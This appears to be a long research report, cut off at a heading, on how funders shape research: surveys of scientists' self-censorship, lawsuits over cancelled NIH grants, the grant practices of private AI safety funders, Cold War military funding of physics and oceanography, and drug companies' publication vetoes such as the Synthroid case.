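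Eric Welch, Timothy Johnson and colleagues surveyed academic scientists about self-censorship, using a random sample from SciOPS, a standing panel based at Arizona State University. They asked the 280 respondents, from 131 universities, what steps they had taken since January 2025 because they feared consequences for their work or career. More than half had reviewed or adjusted keywords in proposals, and almost half had reframed a topic. Over a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public, according to The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*.

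With 280 answers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, even if everyone invited was equally likely to reply. SciOPS calls the survey nationally representative, but it covered only some fields, and scientists upset by the changes may have been more likely to answer. The 55% keyword figure may also include people who checked their proposals but changed nothing. Even so, ordinary scientists in fields such as chemistry and engineering reported editing their language about as often as the researchers in Kempner's study, all of whom had been on a list. Dropping a topic out of caution also seems to have become more common since that study, although the two surveys worded the question differently.

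The third survey, the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026), has the weakest sample. Scientific societies in ecology, evolution and marine science emailed it to more than 36,000 members in June 2026, and the organisers analysed 977 responses, or just under 3%. Of these respondents, 51% reported a chilling effect on free speech and 47% had felt the effects of funding freezes. If nobody else on the mailing lists had experienced a chilling effect, the true figure would be about 1.4%. The survey offered positive and neutral answers, but researchers who had lost funding still had more reason to respond. It is useful mainly as a collection of experiences from people working on climate and wildlife, fields that the other two surveys barely separate out.

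Like Kempner's study, all three surveys lack a comparison group, so some of the changes they found may have been routine.

Most scientists in the SciOPS survey had not changed how hard they tried for federal money, and only a small proportion had raised more elsewhere. The HIV team said leaving the NIH was hard for a project of its size because companies and foundations were not offering grants that large for a single study of the social causes of poor health. While the team waited to learn whether a court order would restore its funding, it was planning to study fewer cities and interview fewer people.

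## Do the rules of public grantmaking protect researchers better than private discretion?

When federal agencies cancelled research grants in 2025, researchers could sue, and some got their funding back. An AI safety researcher who loses a private grant rarely has that option, because no law requires a foundation to treat applicants evenly or explain its decisions. Public grantees have much stronger formal protection, and the lawsuits since 2025 have tested how well it works when the government itself wants to end the grants.

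### Protection on paper

Federal agencies publish what they want to fund and how they will judge applications. At the NIH, reviewers with a conflict of interest must withdraw, and applicants receive the reviewers' written comments. When the cancellations began, the health department's regulations allowed the agency to end a grant early only if the grantee had broken its terms, the grantee agreed, or there was some other good cause. CSPI, a consumer group that helped bring the main lawsuit against the NIH, lists these grounds in *NIH Grants Termination*. Researchers can also appeal within the agency, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request its records.

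Two more protections depend on the courts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a judge can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not give a reasoned explanation. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish people for their views, even by withdrawing money, but does not oblige it to fund every subject. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished between closing a programme and singling out disfavoured speakers within it. By that test, an agency could close its whole programme on air pollution, but could not keep the programme and cancel only the grants of researchers who argue that poor neighbourhoods suffer most.

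The grant agreement protects a researcher with a private grant by setting the amount, the purpose and the conditions under which the funder may stop paying. American tax law also requires private foundations to give away about 5% of their assets a year, list their grants in a public tax return and avoid enriching insiders. These rules protect the public, which subsidises foundations through tax breaks. They do not entitle a grantee to an explanation, an appeal or a renewal, and any further protection is up to the funder. Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose tax return lists the grants but not the donor behind each one.

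A private grantee may be better off in one respect, because an independent researcher or nonprofit signs its own agreement with a foundation and can ask an ordinary court to enforce it. A university usually holds a federal grant on the researcher's behalf, so the researcher has not signed the agreement with the government. This difference mattered in the lawsuits over federal grants.

### What the NIH's grantees won

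On 2 April 2025, four scientists, the American Public Health Association, a reproductive health organisation and a union that represents many researchers sued the NIH. The agency's own appeals process was slower to respond than the court. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Supplemental Appendix* (2025), a collection of court documents, lists appeals from mid-April and reply letters dated 27 May. By then, Judge William Young had held a hearing in the lawsuit.

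On 16 June, Young ruled for the researchers. He found that the NIH's directives and cancellation letters contained no real reasoning and ignored the people who had relied on the grants. He also considered the cancellations discriminatory and said he "would be blind not to call it out" (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). A week later, 82 days after the lawsuit began, he declared the directives and the resulting cancellations void. His order covered the grants of the plaintiffs and their members.

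The government asked the Supreme Court to pause the ruling. On 21 August 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the court voted 5–4 to grant part of the request and 5–4 to deny the rest. The first vote freed the NIH, at least temporarily, from paying about $783 million in grants, according to WBHM's *Supreme Court allows NIH to stop making nearly $800M in research grants*. The second left the directives void. Four justices would have paused the whole ruling and four would have paused none of it, so Justice Amy Coney Barrett decided both votes.

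Barrett relied on the Tucker Act, which sends most contract disputes with the government to the Court of Federal Claims. She thought a challenge to a cancelled grant belonged there, while a challenge to an agency's policy belonged in an ordinary federal court. The claims court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project. Barrett accepted that researchers might have to bring the two cases one after the other. Chief Justice John Roberts thought this made little sense, since a judge who could strike down the policy should also be able to undo the cancellations it had caused.

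The researchers' dependence on the NIH also counted against them. The majority reasoned that researchers who couldn't continue without federal money couldn't repay it if the government eventually won. In the University of California case, by contrast, the lack of other funding helped researchers show that the cancellations had harmed them. In the earlier formula for the cost of speaking out, r is the share of lost money that other funders would replace. A low r can therefore make it easier to bring a case but harder to keep the money during the litigation.

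### Who got no relief

The second part of the APHA case concerned applications that the NIH had shelved or refused to consider. The two sides settled it on 29 December 2025, almost nine months after the lawsuit began, and a group of states settled a parallel case. The NIH agreed to judge the applications by its normal scientific process, without using the void directives. It also agreed not to reject researchers because their eligibility for early-career grants had run out while they waited.

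In the settlement, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Concerning Outstanding Claims* (2025), the NIH agreed to decide on listed applications but did not promise to fund any of them. The last deadline was 31 July 2026, almost 16 months after the lawsuit began. The settlement excluded the cancelled grants that Young had ruled on. Chemistry World reported that it covered more than 5,000 grants nationwide, but researchers who belonged to none of the groups that had sued could not rely on it.

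On the first day, the NIH approved 499 of 528 renewals in the states' case and 135 of 146 in the APHA case, according to Seger (2026), in *Legal Actions Yield Positive Results for NIH Grantees*. That is about 94%, compared with the agency's normal 98% to 99%, so these projects failed to win renewal at least three times as often as usual. Some may have had scientific problems, but the judge's continuing power to enforce the agreement did not bring their approval rate up to normal.

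At the University of California, whether the courts protected researchers depended on why their grants had ended. Researchers sued numerous federal agencies on 4 June 2025, and 19 days later a judge ordered three of the agencies to restore the grants while the case continued. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld this order for researchers who had lost grants because of their perceived views on diversity or environmental justice. It reversed the order for those who complained only that they had received an unexplained form letter, because it considered this a contract dispute. The researchers objected that they had no contract with the government, since the university held the grants. The court rejected this argument, so a researcher whose university won't sue may find no court willing to hear her complaint about a missing explanation.

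The decision gives agencies a reason to explain less. The winning researchers could cite keyword searches and public announcements as evidence that the agencies had targeted their views, but a bare form letter reveals little. First Circuit judges, who hear appeals from Massachusetts and nearby states, raised a similar concern in September 2026 in a case about closing federal programmes. They suggested that the administration had deliberately avoided written guidance to escape review, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Hints Trump Admin Sought To Skirt Review Of Cuts*.

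Appeals courts have been more willing to strike down general policies than to order payment. In January 2026, the First Circuit used Barrett's reasoning to block an NIH cap on overhead costs, according to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). In August, it ruled that agencies could not freeze grants en masse but that judges could not order them to pay, according to Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026). The limits on what judges can order may still change, since in October judges on the same court seemed doubtful that Harvard's dispute over more than $2 billion in grants belonged in the claims court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

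Neither of the two main research cases had produced a final result by the summer of 2026, and few small nonprofits could wait that long for their main grant. In January, the First Circuit heard the NIH's appeal against Young's ruling, and in September the ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs, still described the case as ongoing. The University of California researchers were still asking for a final judgment in July, though they had reached a provisional settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Chambers' *UC Researcher Plaintiffs File for Class Certification and Summary Judgment*.

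### The lawsuit over words

Researchers' win against one set of directives did not stop the NIH from adopting new ones. In September 2026, 17 researchers brought a class action on behalf of two nationwide groups of researchers over the agency's screening of grants for disfavoured terms. They accept that the government may set priorities, but argue that making researchers remove words such as "equity" and "climate change" targets their viewpoints (ACLU, *Salles v. National Institutes of Health*, 2026). Four of the 17 sued under pseudonyms, apparently because they thought it risky to be identified even with lawyers and a constitutional claim.

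Arghavan Salles, a surgeon at Stanford, lost a grant to study sexual harassment in biomedical research. When she applied for another award in January 2026, she had to describe more than 15 years of work without using "gender", "equity" or "sexual" because she feared the screening tool would flag her. Andrea Rosso, who studies dementia, had offered to reword a grant of nearly $10 million, but the NIH cancelled it in August, in its final year (Knott 2026, *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit*).

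Two other plaintiffs were still waiting for an answer from the NIH in September, according to *NIH Censors Crucial Research in Alzheimer's, Kidney Disease, and More, Researchers Share* (Walgrove, 2026). Kelton Minor had removed every mention of climate from his proposal at the agency's request, while Sara Jackson had refused to remove references to LGBTQ+ people from hers. Their lawyers chose these cases to make a point, so the cases do not show how often this happens. But if even researchers who comply get no decision, others cannot tell how to protect their proposals, and some may avoid these subjects altogether.

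### Rewriting the rules

The government has also tried to change the rules for future grants. An executive order of 7 August 2025 told agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advice. It also called for standard grant terms that would let agencies cancel awards when agency priorities changed, which was the usual reason for the 2025 cancellations.

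Until November 2025, about half of the NIH's institutes relied mainly on "paylines", cut-offs based on peer review scores, to decide which proposals to fund. They must now weigh scores alongside the agency's priorities and budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. This makes it easier to reject a good proposal for political reasons without saying so. But it could also help unusual work, because directors can more easily fund projects that cautious reviewers marked down.

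Courts and Congress have resisted some of these changes. In July 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the administration could not use a change in policy to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. In November, she refused to pause her judgment and criticised the government for deliberately slowing the case, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*. The ruling concerns grants already awarded, so broader cancellation terms in new grants could still cause problems for researchers.

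Congress's auditors found in August 2025 that the health department broke the law by withholding NIH funds. Congress now requires the department to notify it after ending an award or declining to continue one. Bills to limit the power to cancel grants had not become law by April 2026.

In September 2026, the White House budget office helped draft an order to create a board that could veto NIH grants. Several senators objected, including the Republican Susan Collins, and the administration withdrew the plan within days. *Don't Be Fooled* (Abramsky, 2026), an opinion piece, says the administration would not promise to drop the idea for good. The plaintiffs in the class action claim that officials above the institutes already block projects the institutes have approved. If they are right, the NIH already has much of what the board was meant to provide.

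### What private funders have promised

AI safety funders have adopted some safeguards voluntarily. Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, but as of November 2026 it omitted $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, announced in July, and Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million. According to Manifund, one fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. The OpenAI Foundation had released no list of its AI grants, while Manifund publishes every proposal and donation on its site.

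Even a complete database would show only successful applicants. If a funder were punishing critics, the evidence would be among the rejections, which the NIH does not publish either. Publicity can also expose researchers to attack, and most of the researchers on the 2003 list of NIH grants believed it had exposed them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spreads its decisions among more people. Twelve part-time evaluators worked on its 2026 main round, two of them anonymously. Another 40 or so people can each approve faster grants from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A researcher who has offended one of them could still get support from another. But the donors and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, make the final decisions, and in 2026 SFC held back some grants that evaluators had recommended.

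SFC's panel of outside advisers cannot approve or veto grants, and SFC has corrected earlier messages that said it could. NIH advisory councils also leave the final decision to someone else, but they are part of a process set out in law, while SFC could drop its panel at any time.

To address conflicts of interest, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default donate the shares they acquire by investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The policy covers the two organisations' investments, and Manifund's description of it does not mention shares that the organisations' donors own personally.

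Astralis, a European fund, goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, including Anthropic's staff, who are likely to be one of the field's largest sources of new money. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy, and says that no single donor dominates its pool. But Astralis does not accept unsolicited applications, so a researcher it overlooks has no formal way to ask for reconsideration.

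These conflict policies limit who can influence the funder. They say little about how the funder must treat a grantee, which is where the public rules are stronger:

| | Federal research grant | Private AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published calls and criteria, though the NIH's list of flagged terms is unpublished | Some open calls, but most large funders find grantees themselves |
| Reasons | Reviewers' comments, and a legal duty to explain cancellations | At the funder's discretion |
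| Appeal | Within the agency | No general right |
| Outside enforcement | Courts, Congress and its auditors | Courts, if the funder breaks the grant agreement |

### The case for discretion

Private funders can be much faster than public agencies. BlueDot, which helps people move into AI safety, decides on its smallest grants in five days on average and on career grants in 12. Applying for one of the small grants takes about 15 minutes. NIH applications go through months of review. A new problem in AI can appear and become obsolete in that time, and requiring private funds to convene a panel and document every decision would slow them down.

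But private funders are not always quick. SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Its process involves more people and more disagreement than a single grantmaker's decision, and the dispute over which grants to arrange added delays. Private funders therefore gain some of their speed by leaving out the safeguards that would protect an unpopular applicant.

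Discretion can also help unusual work. One evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with a personal budget can back a project that most experts would reject, and nobody has to show that it fits a published priority.

Private funders also don't have to change their priorities after an election. A foundation could keep funding research on climate and health after the NIH dropped it, if it had enough money and its donors agreed. But donors can change course for their own reasons. Good Ventures left several areas in 2024 and partly reversed itself the next year, and its grantees could not ask a court for more time. A president who wants to cut off a field has to deal with judges, senators and other agencies.

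### Which effects the rules restrain

Public rules give the most protection to a researcher who loses an existing grant because of her views, since they make such a penalty slower, more visible and sometimes reversible. They do much less against agenda steering, because the government may lawfully close a whole programme or decide that a subject is no longer a priority. A scientist could then lose her funding even if nobody objected to her views.

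The rules have also failed to prevent self-censorship. The APA and the First Amendment were in force when more than half of the scientists in the SciOPS survey reported reviewing or changing keywords. A researcher who sues might recover her grant in a year, but she has to pay her staff in the meantime. The right to sue helps even less with a rejected application, since she can seldom prove why the agency turned it down.

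Private funders' safeguards mainly limit influence over who gets funded and what gets studied. Using several evaluators makes it less likely that one person's taste decides who enters the field, and refusing AI companies' money or shares reduces those companies' influence over research topics. Neither safeguard stops a funder from dropping a grantee over something the grantee said, as SFF did with John Wentworth.

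Neither system gives researchers much protection when a grant expires. The NIH has no legal obligation to continue a project beyond the current year's payment, and a foundation can decline to renew without giving a reason. But private funders could fix part of the problem by promising in the grant agreement to stop payment only for misconduct, misuse of funds or failure to do the work. They could still choose grantees as quickly and freely as they do now, and a grantee could enforce the promise in an ordinary court.

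## Does military funding change what scientists study and publish?

In the 1950s, nearly all the money for basic physics in the United States came from the armed forces and the agency that made their nuclear weapons. American physicists depended on one part of the government more than university biomedical researchers now depend on the health department. Historians agree that the money made physics much larger, but they disagree about whether it changed what physicists were trying to find out.

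### The dispute over Cold War physics

The historian Paul Forman argued in a 1987 article that military funding had changed what scientists studied and published. According to his figures, as given in an MIT lecture on the article (Kaiser 2020), funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the 15 years that began just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of this funding in 1949. Congress set up a civilian alternative, the National Science Foundation (NSF), in 1950, but the defence-related share was 98% in 1954. These shares include funding from the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex.

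Forman thought the money had drawn physicists away from understanding nature and towards techniques and devices the military could use. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. According to Physics Today, the Office of Naval Research asked the physicist Charles Townes to organise a conference on the technological uses of this work while he was negotiating a contract with the Air Force. His committee called the 1959 meeting "Quantum Electronics", which placed the subject between physics and engineering. The Navy had encouraged a new field to define itself by its uses, though it did not dictate the field's findings.

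In 1990 the historian Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics had flourished under this patronage and become more diverse. The growth included high-energy particle physics, which studies the basic constituents of matter and had no obvious military use. In Kevles's account, physicists kept their own aims and also influenced their patrons. They helped to speed up the missile programme, and from 1951 a science advisory committee gave them access to the White House.

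The military paid for particle physics as well as gadgets. The historian Audra Wolfe, in *Defending Cold War Science*, points out that American leaders also valued "pure" science for ideological reasons, because open research advertised a free society. A physicist studying subatomic particles could therefore follow her own curiosity and serve her funder's purposes at once. Wolfe accepts that most military money came with conditions, but she thinks historians who look only at the funding miss why governments wanted the science.

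Forman and Kevles could both be right about the facts. Without military funding, physics would probably have been much smaller, so the money may have increased both pure and applied work while raising the applied share. Nobody can observe what that share would have been without the funding.

The growth in physics students is easier to attribute to government policy. Kaiser found that after 1945 the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast as in all other fields combined, and later fell more sharply. Neither change followed the number of Americans of graduate-school age, which fell during the boom. Kaiser attributes both changes to deliberate policies and incentives. Some of the students would presumably have chosen another subject if physics had offered fewer places.

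### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

Military influence on research is easier to see in oceanography, because the Navy dominated the field and had specific questions. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that Navy money created important areas of ocean science and restricted others.

The Navy needed to know how sound travels under water to find submarines. Sonar signals behaved oddly around the thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops quickly between the warm surface and the cold depths, so the Navy paid scientists to study it. They found that differences in density, together with the Earth's rotation, drive deep currents that carry cold water towards warm regions and back, and that these currents create the thermocline. Before this, many people had not realised that the deep ocean mixed at all. Oreskes concludes that the Navy drew attention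 to something almost everyone else had ignored.

The Navy, the main funder of American marine research, had much less interest in what lived in the sea. In 1965 Frederick Aldrich proposed using Alvin, a Navy-funded research submersible, to study giant squid. Alvin spent its early years on salvage, acoustics and other naval work, and Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live giant squid only in 2004, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Aldrich might not have found one with Alvin, but his question fell outside the Navy's main interests.

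Watkins and Ohnesorge, in their 2023 review of *Science on a Mission*, note that the Navy's priorities discouraged research into the harm its own technology might do. One neglected subject was the effect of underwater sound on marine animals. When oceanographers later planned to track climate change by sending sound through the sea to measure its temperature, public pressure forced them to study the effects on marine mammals first. They knew little about these effects despite decades of work on underwater sound.

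In an episode known as the Palace Revolt, scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts openly protested that the Navy's influence was pulling the institution away from basic science. Their protest is evidence against a general climate of fear, although it doesn't show what individual scientists left out of their proposals.

### The secrecy rules

The government can classify military research, which limits the data and results to people with a security clearance. It can also require pre-publication review in a contract. A standard Pentagon clause requires contractors to get approval before they release even unclassified information, except for work that officials have designated as fundamental research.

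Classification slowed ocean science. The Navy's maps of the sea floor contained evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, but scientists who had seen the maps couldn't discuss them with colleagues who lacked clearance, which only US citizens could get. Oceanographers partly got around this by blurring the maps until the Navy was willing to share them. The blurred maps showed the general shape of the sea floor without the details.

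In the early 1980s, officials also kept dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended, using export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, according to Physics Today. Several scientific societies protested, while a few began to censor themselves.

President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It protects "fundamental research", basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The White House promised in a 1985 statement, held by the Reagan Library, that the products of this research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires secrecy, the government is supposed to classify the project. COGR, an association of research universities,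 understands the directive to require that decision before the funding is awarded, so a researcher should know from the start whether she can publish.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, identified a loophole in NSDD-189 soon after the directive appeared. The directive does not override restrictions in existing laws, including the export controls that officials had just been using. Congress later moved all satellites, including research satellites, under stricter export rules, and COGR complained about the change. The Pentagon has also reaffirmed the policy to the armed services in a memorandum that the universities' association AAU published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The memorandum suggests that some contracts had departed from the policy, but not how many.

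We know only roughly how much university work each rule covers. The Pentagon's budget uses the code 6.1 for basic research and 6.2 for applied research. *Militarily Critical Technologies List* describes a proposed Pentagon directive that would count all university work in both categories as fundamental research, but would give companies the same freedom only for basic research. The two categories probably include most of the work universities do for the military on their own campuses. Some universities run separate laboratories for classified work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. There seems to be no published figure for the share of university defence research that is classified or subject to pre-publication review.

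A security clearance also gave the government power over the scientist who held it. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of a history of the early Cold War, describes loyalty oaths, FBI investigations, security hearings and refusals to let American scientists travel abroad. These measures put more pressure on what scientists said about politics, including nuclear policy, than on what they wrote about physics. NSDD-189 would not have protected these scientists, since it covers only research results.

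### Researchers who left NASA's programme

Goldfarb (2008), in *The effect of government contracting on academic research*, tried to measure how much a typical researcher gives up by working for a sponsor with practical aims, which historical cases cannot show. The data came from NASA, a civilian agency that, like the military, buys research to solve its own engineering problems. According to an earlier version with the same title (Goldfarb, 2001), the study followed 221 university researchers whom NASA's aerospace engineering programme had funded in 1981, and compared their publications and citations with whether they stayed in the programme.

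By 1988, 79% of the researchers had left the programme, leaving about 46. Staying seemed to hurt researchers' academic reputations somewhat, which gave them a reason to look for less restrictive funding. NASA struggled to identify researchers who would produce knowledge it could use.

Some of the 79% may have retired, changed subject or failed to win another grant, and better-known researchers may have left for better offers. Goldfarb used a statistical model of who left to allow for this selection, but such models depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The finding is about academic output, so it does not show whether the engineers who stayed did more useful work. It also comes from one NASA programme, and a military programme could differ.

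The researchers who left had somewhere else to go. For many of them, other funders must have been able to replace a fairly high share of the lost money, which is r in the formula for the cost of speaking out. By contrast, a physicist in 1954 could move between the Navy, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, but only 2% of the money for basic physics came from outside the defence agencies.

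### Project Camelot

The military's support for social science has been less secure than its support for physics. The largest social science project it planned in the 1960s ended before the research started. Rohde (2007), in *Counterinsurgency on Contract*, reconstructs the episode from government and university archives.

Project Camelot was an unclassified Army study, run from an office at American University in Washington, that aimed to predict when a society would have a violent revolution. The Army expected to spend $4 million to $6 million over three to four years. The researchers planned to compare 21 conflicts since 1940, study five countries in depth and then test their model on one more. Many of them hoped to influence the Army by showing it how to deal with unrest without force.

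In the spring of 1965, the anthropologist Hugo Nutini promoted the study to academics in Chile and told them that the NSF was paying for it. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist working in Santiago, showed them an Army document that identified the real sponsor. Chilean newspapers denounced a "Pentagon plot", and on 8 July 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the project.

Rohde disputes the many histories that present Camelot as the moment when American social scientists turned against military money. She argues that the State Department used the scandal to win a dispute with the Pentagon over who controlled foreign policy, and that most scholars who commented were sorry to lose the project. The State Department then began to review government-sponsored foreign research for diplomatic risk. It refused only six of 284 studies in the first two years of review, but in the first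 year it attached extra conditions to 40%, typically a higher level of classification or closer coordination with embassies. Grants to universities were exempt.

Scholars resented this review more than they had resented the Army's sponsorship. The sociologist William Goode complained that prior approval would make them look like the government's "vassals, lackeys". The Pentagon had spent generously on their work, while the State Department had little money for research and, in their view, little respect for it. They may have been right about the review, but their gratitude to the Pentagon made it harder to discuss how its money affected their research. When someone at a scholarly meeting in December 1965 suggested that military sponsorship might raise ethical problems, "he was demolished by the panel" of fellow academics, according to a newsletter that Rohde cites.

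Camelot also harmed researchers who had nothing to do with it. Chilean legislators denounced Dale Johnson, an American studying the country's industrialists, for "Yankee espionage". *A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966) quotes a Chilean sociologist as saying that since the affair "we are very careful" about visiting Americans.

### The end of Minerva

From 1969, Congress's Mansfield Amendments also limited the Pentagon to funding basic research with a direct or apparent relation to a military function. Evans (2025) writes in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative* that much of the work moved to the NSF, which didn't get enough extra money to keep it going. The September 11 attacks and the wars that followed revived the Pentagon's interest in other societies, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates launched the Minerva Research Initiative to fund university social science. In 2020, according to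 Evans, a senior official who didn't believe in the social sciences almost closed it, although a National Academies review that year judged its research to be high quality.

In March 2025 the Pentagon ended the programme. It discontinued 91 social science studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year (Department of Defense, *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research, Prioritizes Fiscal Responsibility*, 2025). The cancelled studies included work on migration, climate and extremist language online. The department said it would concentrate on technologies such as hypersonic weapons and AI for the battlefield. In November it cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six (McKenzie, *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*, 2025).

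Eli Berman, a University of California economist, had received Minerva money since 2009. His latest grant paid for a three-year study of patterns of combat between Israel and Gaza. On 28 February 2025, the day Department of Defense applications for the next round of Minerva grants were due, he received an email saying that his project no longer served the programme's goals. An internal spreadsheet listed an executive order on foreign aid as the reason for the cancellation, but didn't explain why a study of combat counted as aid. That September, the district court in *Thakur v. Trump* extended its order protecting University of California grants to cover grants from the Pentagon. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling on form letters concerned other agencies, but it may weaken that protection.

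Closing Minerva was a clear case of agenda steering, because the Pentagon stopped funding a whole kind of question. Officials did not dispute any of the findings. Evans, who lost three defence grants, including one on AI policy, still criticised the closure in a defence news outlet within weeks, but a researcher who has already lost her grants has less to fear from speaking out than one who still has them.

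### Did the money change results?

There is much less evidence that military sponsors changed the findings of unclassified research. One reason may be that they usually needed accurate results. A navy that relies on a wrong model of sonar can lose submarines, whereas a drinks company can profit from a study that wrongly finds sugar harmless.

This protection fails when a true answer would embarrass the sponsor, as a finding that naval sonar harmed whales might have embarrassed the Navy. In Oreskes's account, hardly anyone was paid to study whether sonar harmed whales, so the Navy did not need to alter the research.

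Her closest example of distorted evidence is an administrator at Woods Hole who promoted burying nuclear waste in the seabed, which would have brought his research programme more government money. He disputed or ignored evidence that the seabed might move. But he was campaigning for a policy, and nobody had asked him to change a paper.

Scientists' own accounts cannot settle whether military funding changed their work. Oceanographers liked to say that they had "painted their projects blue", meaning that they presented pure research as useful to the Navy, but Oreskes found that many later played down how far military needs had shaped their work. Some had shared the Navy's anti-communism, so its priorities had seemed natural to them. Grantees who agree with their funder can sincerely report that it never influenced them, even if it did.

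Much of the evidence comes from historians' studies of a few fields, and some relevant records may still be classified. Reviews have compared industry-funded and independent studies of sugary drinks, but there seem to be no similar reviews of military-funded research. Research on how underwater sound affects marine animals would suit such a review, but the Navy was the field's main funder for decades, and few independent studies existed.

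## How far does drug company funding change results?

In drug research, unlike military research, company-funded studies can be compared with independent studies of the same product. Companies can use a favourable trial to sell a drug that works no better than its rivals. They influence the evidence most directly through contracts that let them decide what researchers may publish.

### Who may publish

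A company that pays for a clinical trial usually hires academic doctors to recruit and treat the patients. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols, or written plans, of 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. An agreement about publication was mentioned in 456 protocols, and 393 of those (86%) let the company block a paper or at least review it first. Only 39 left the researchers free to publish.

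Kasenda and colleagues' 86% figure combines vetoes with the right to comment, because the wording was often too ambiguous to separate them, so it does not mean that most researchers had signed away their right to publish. Kasenda and colleagues also cite a smaller Danish study, in which the sponsor could have prevented publication of half of the 88 trials. Neither number measures how often companies used this power. By 2013, 39% of the trials with restrictions had produced no full journal article, compared with 28% of those without, but there were so few trials without restrictions that chance could explain the gap.

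Readers seldom learned about the restrictions. Among 240 published trials whose protocols gave the company a right to review or block papers, 177 of the articles did not mention that right, and another 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish.

Two concerns justify delaying publication, but not vetoing it permanently. Readers could get a misleading picture if every hospital in a large trial published its own patients' results early, and a company may need a few months to file a patent.

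### Betty Dong and Synthroid

In 1987, Flint Laboratories wanted to show that Synthroid, its thyroid hormone pill, worked better than competing versions. It approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, who had already named Synthroid as one of two preferred brands in a letter published the year before. Both sides expected Synthroid to win, according to *Thyroid Storm*, Rennie's 1997 editorial in the medical journal JAMA.

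Dong signed a contract in 1988 under which her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. The university prohibited such clauses, but its administrators did not review the contract as they should have, and Dong assumed the wording was routine. The company paid $250,000 for the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997).

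Dong's team gave 22 women with underactive thyroids four versions of thyroid hormone in random order, for six weeks each. By the end of 1990 the results showed that all four were equivalent. Dong sent the results to Boots, which had taken over Flint, and Boots spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. It complained to the university's chancellor, but two university investigations found only minor problems.

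JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994, after five experts had reviewed it. A university lawyer had told Dong the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new lawyer told her the university would not defend her team if Boots sued, so she withdrew the paper 12 days before it was due to appear. Boots was trying to sell its drug business at the time, and sold it two months later for $1.4 billion.

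While Dong's team could not publish, company scientists published their own analysis of the team's data in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. They argued that the versions of the drug differed once they adjusted for patients' starting hormone levels. Dong's team thought this adjustment was inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels.

Carter Eckert, the company's president, defended the veto by saying, "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at ..." His concern had some basis. Rennie accepted that although the versions had similar effects on average, individual patients' results varied, which might matter to someone switching pills. But Eckert could have let the paper be published and made this argument in reply.

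The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. That November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the company had broken federal law by misbranding Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. The company dropped its objection within weeks and later apologised. JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after the study ended. Dong's team estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save American patients $356 million a year.

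Many of Dong's colleagues thought she had brought the trouble on herself by signing the contract. Rennie suspected, without survey evidence, that some also worried her stand would drive sponsors to friendlier universities. If he was right, the clause discouraged people who had never signed it from speaking up.

In a survey in the same issue of JAMA, nearly 20% of 2,167 researchers said they had delayed a paper by six months or more. Their reasons included protecting patents as well as slowing the spread of unwelcome findings, so the figure does not measure how common suppression was. According to the survey's lead author, none of the researchers reported interference as serious as in Dong's case.

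### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

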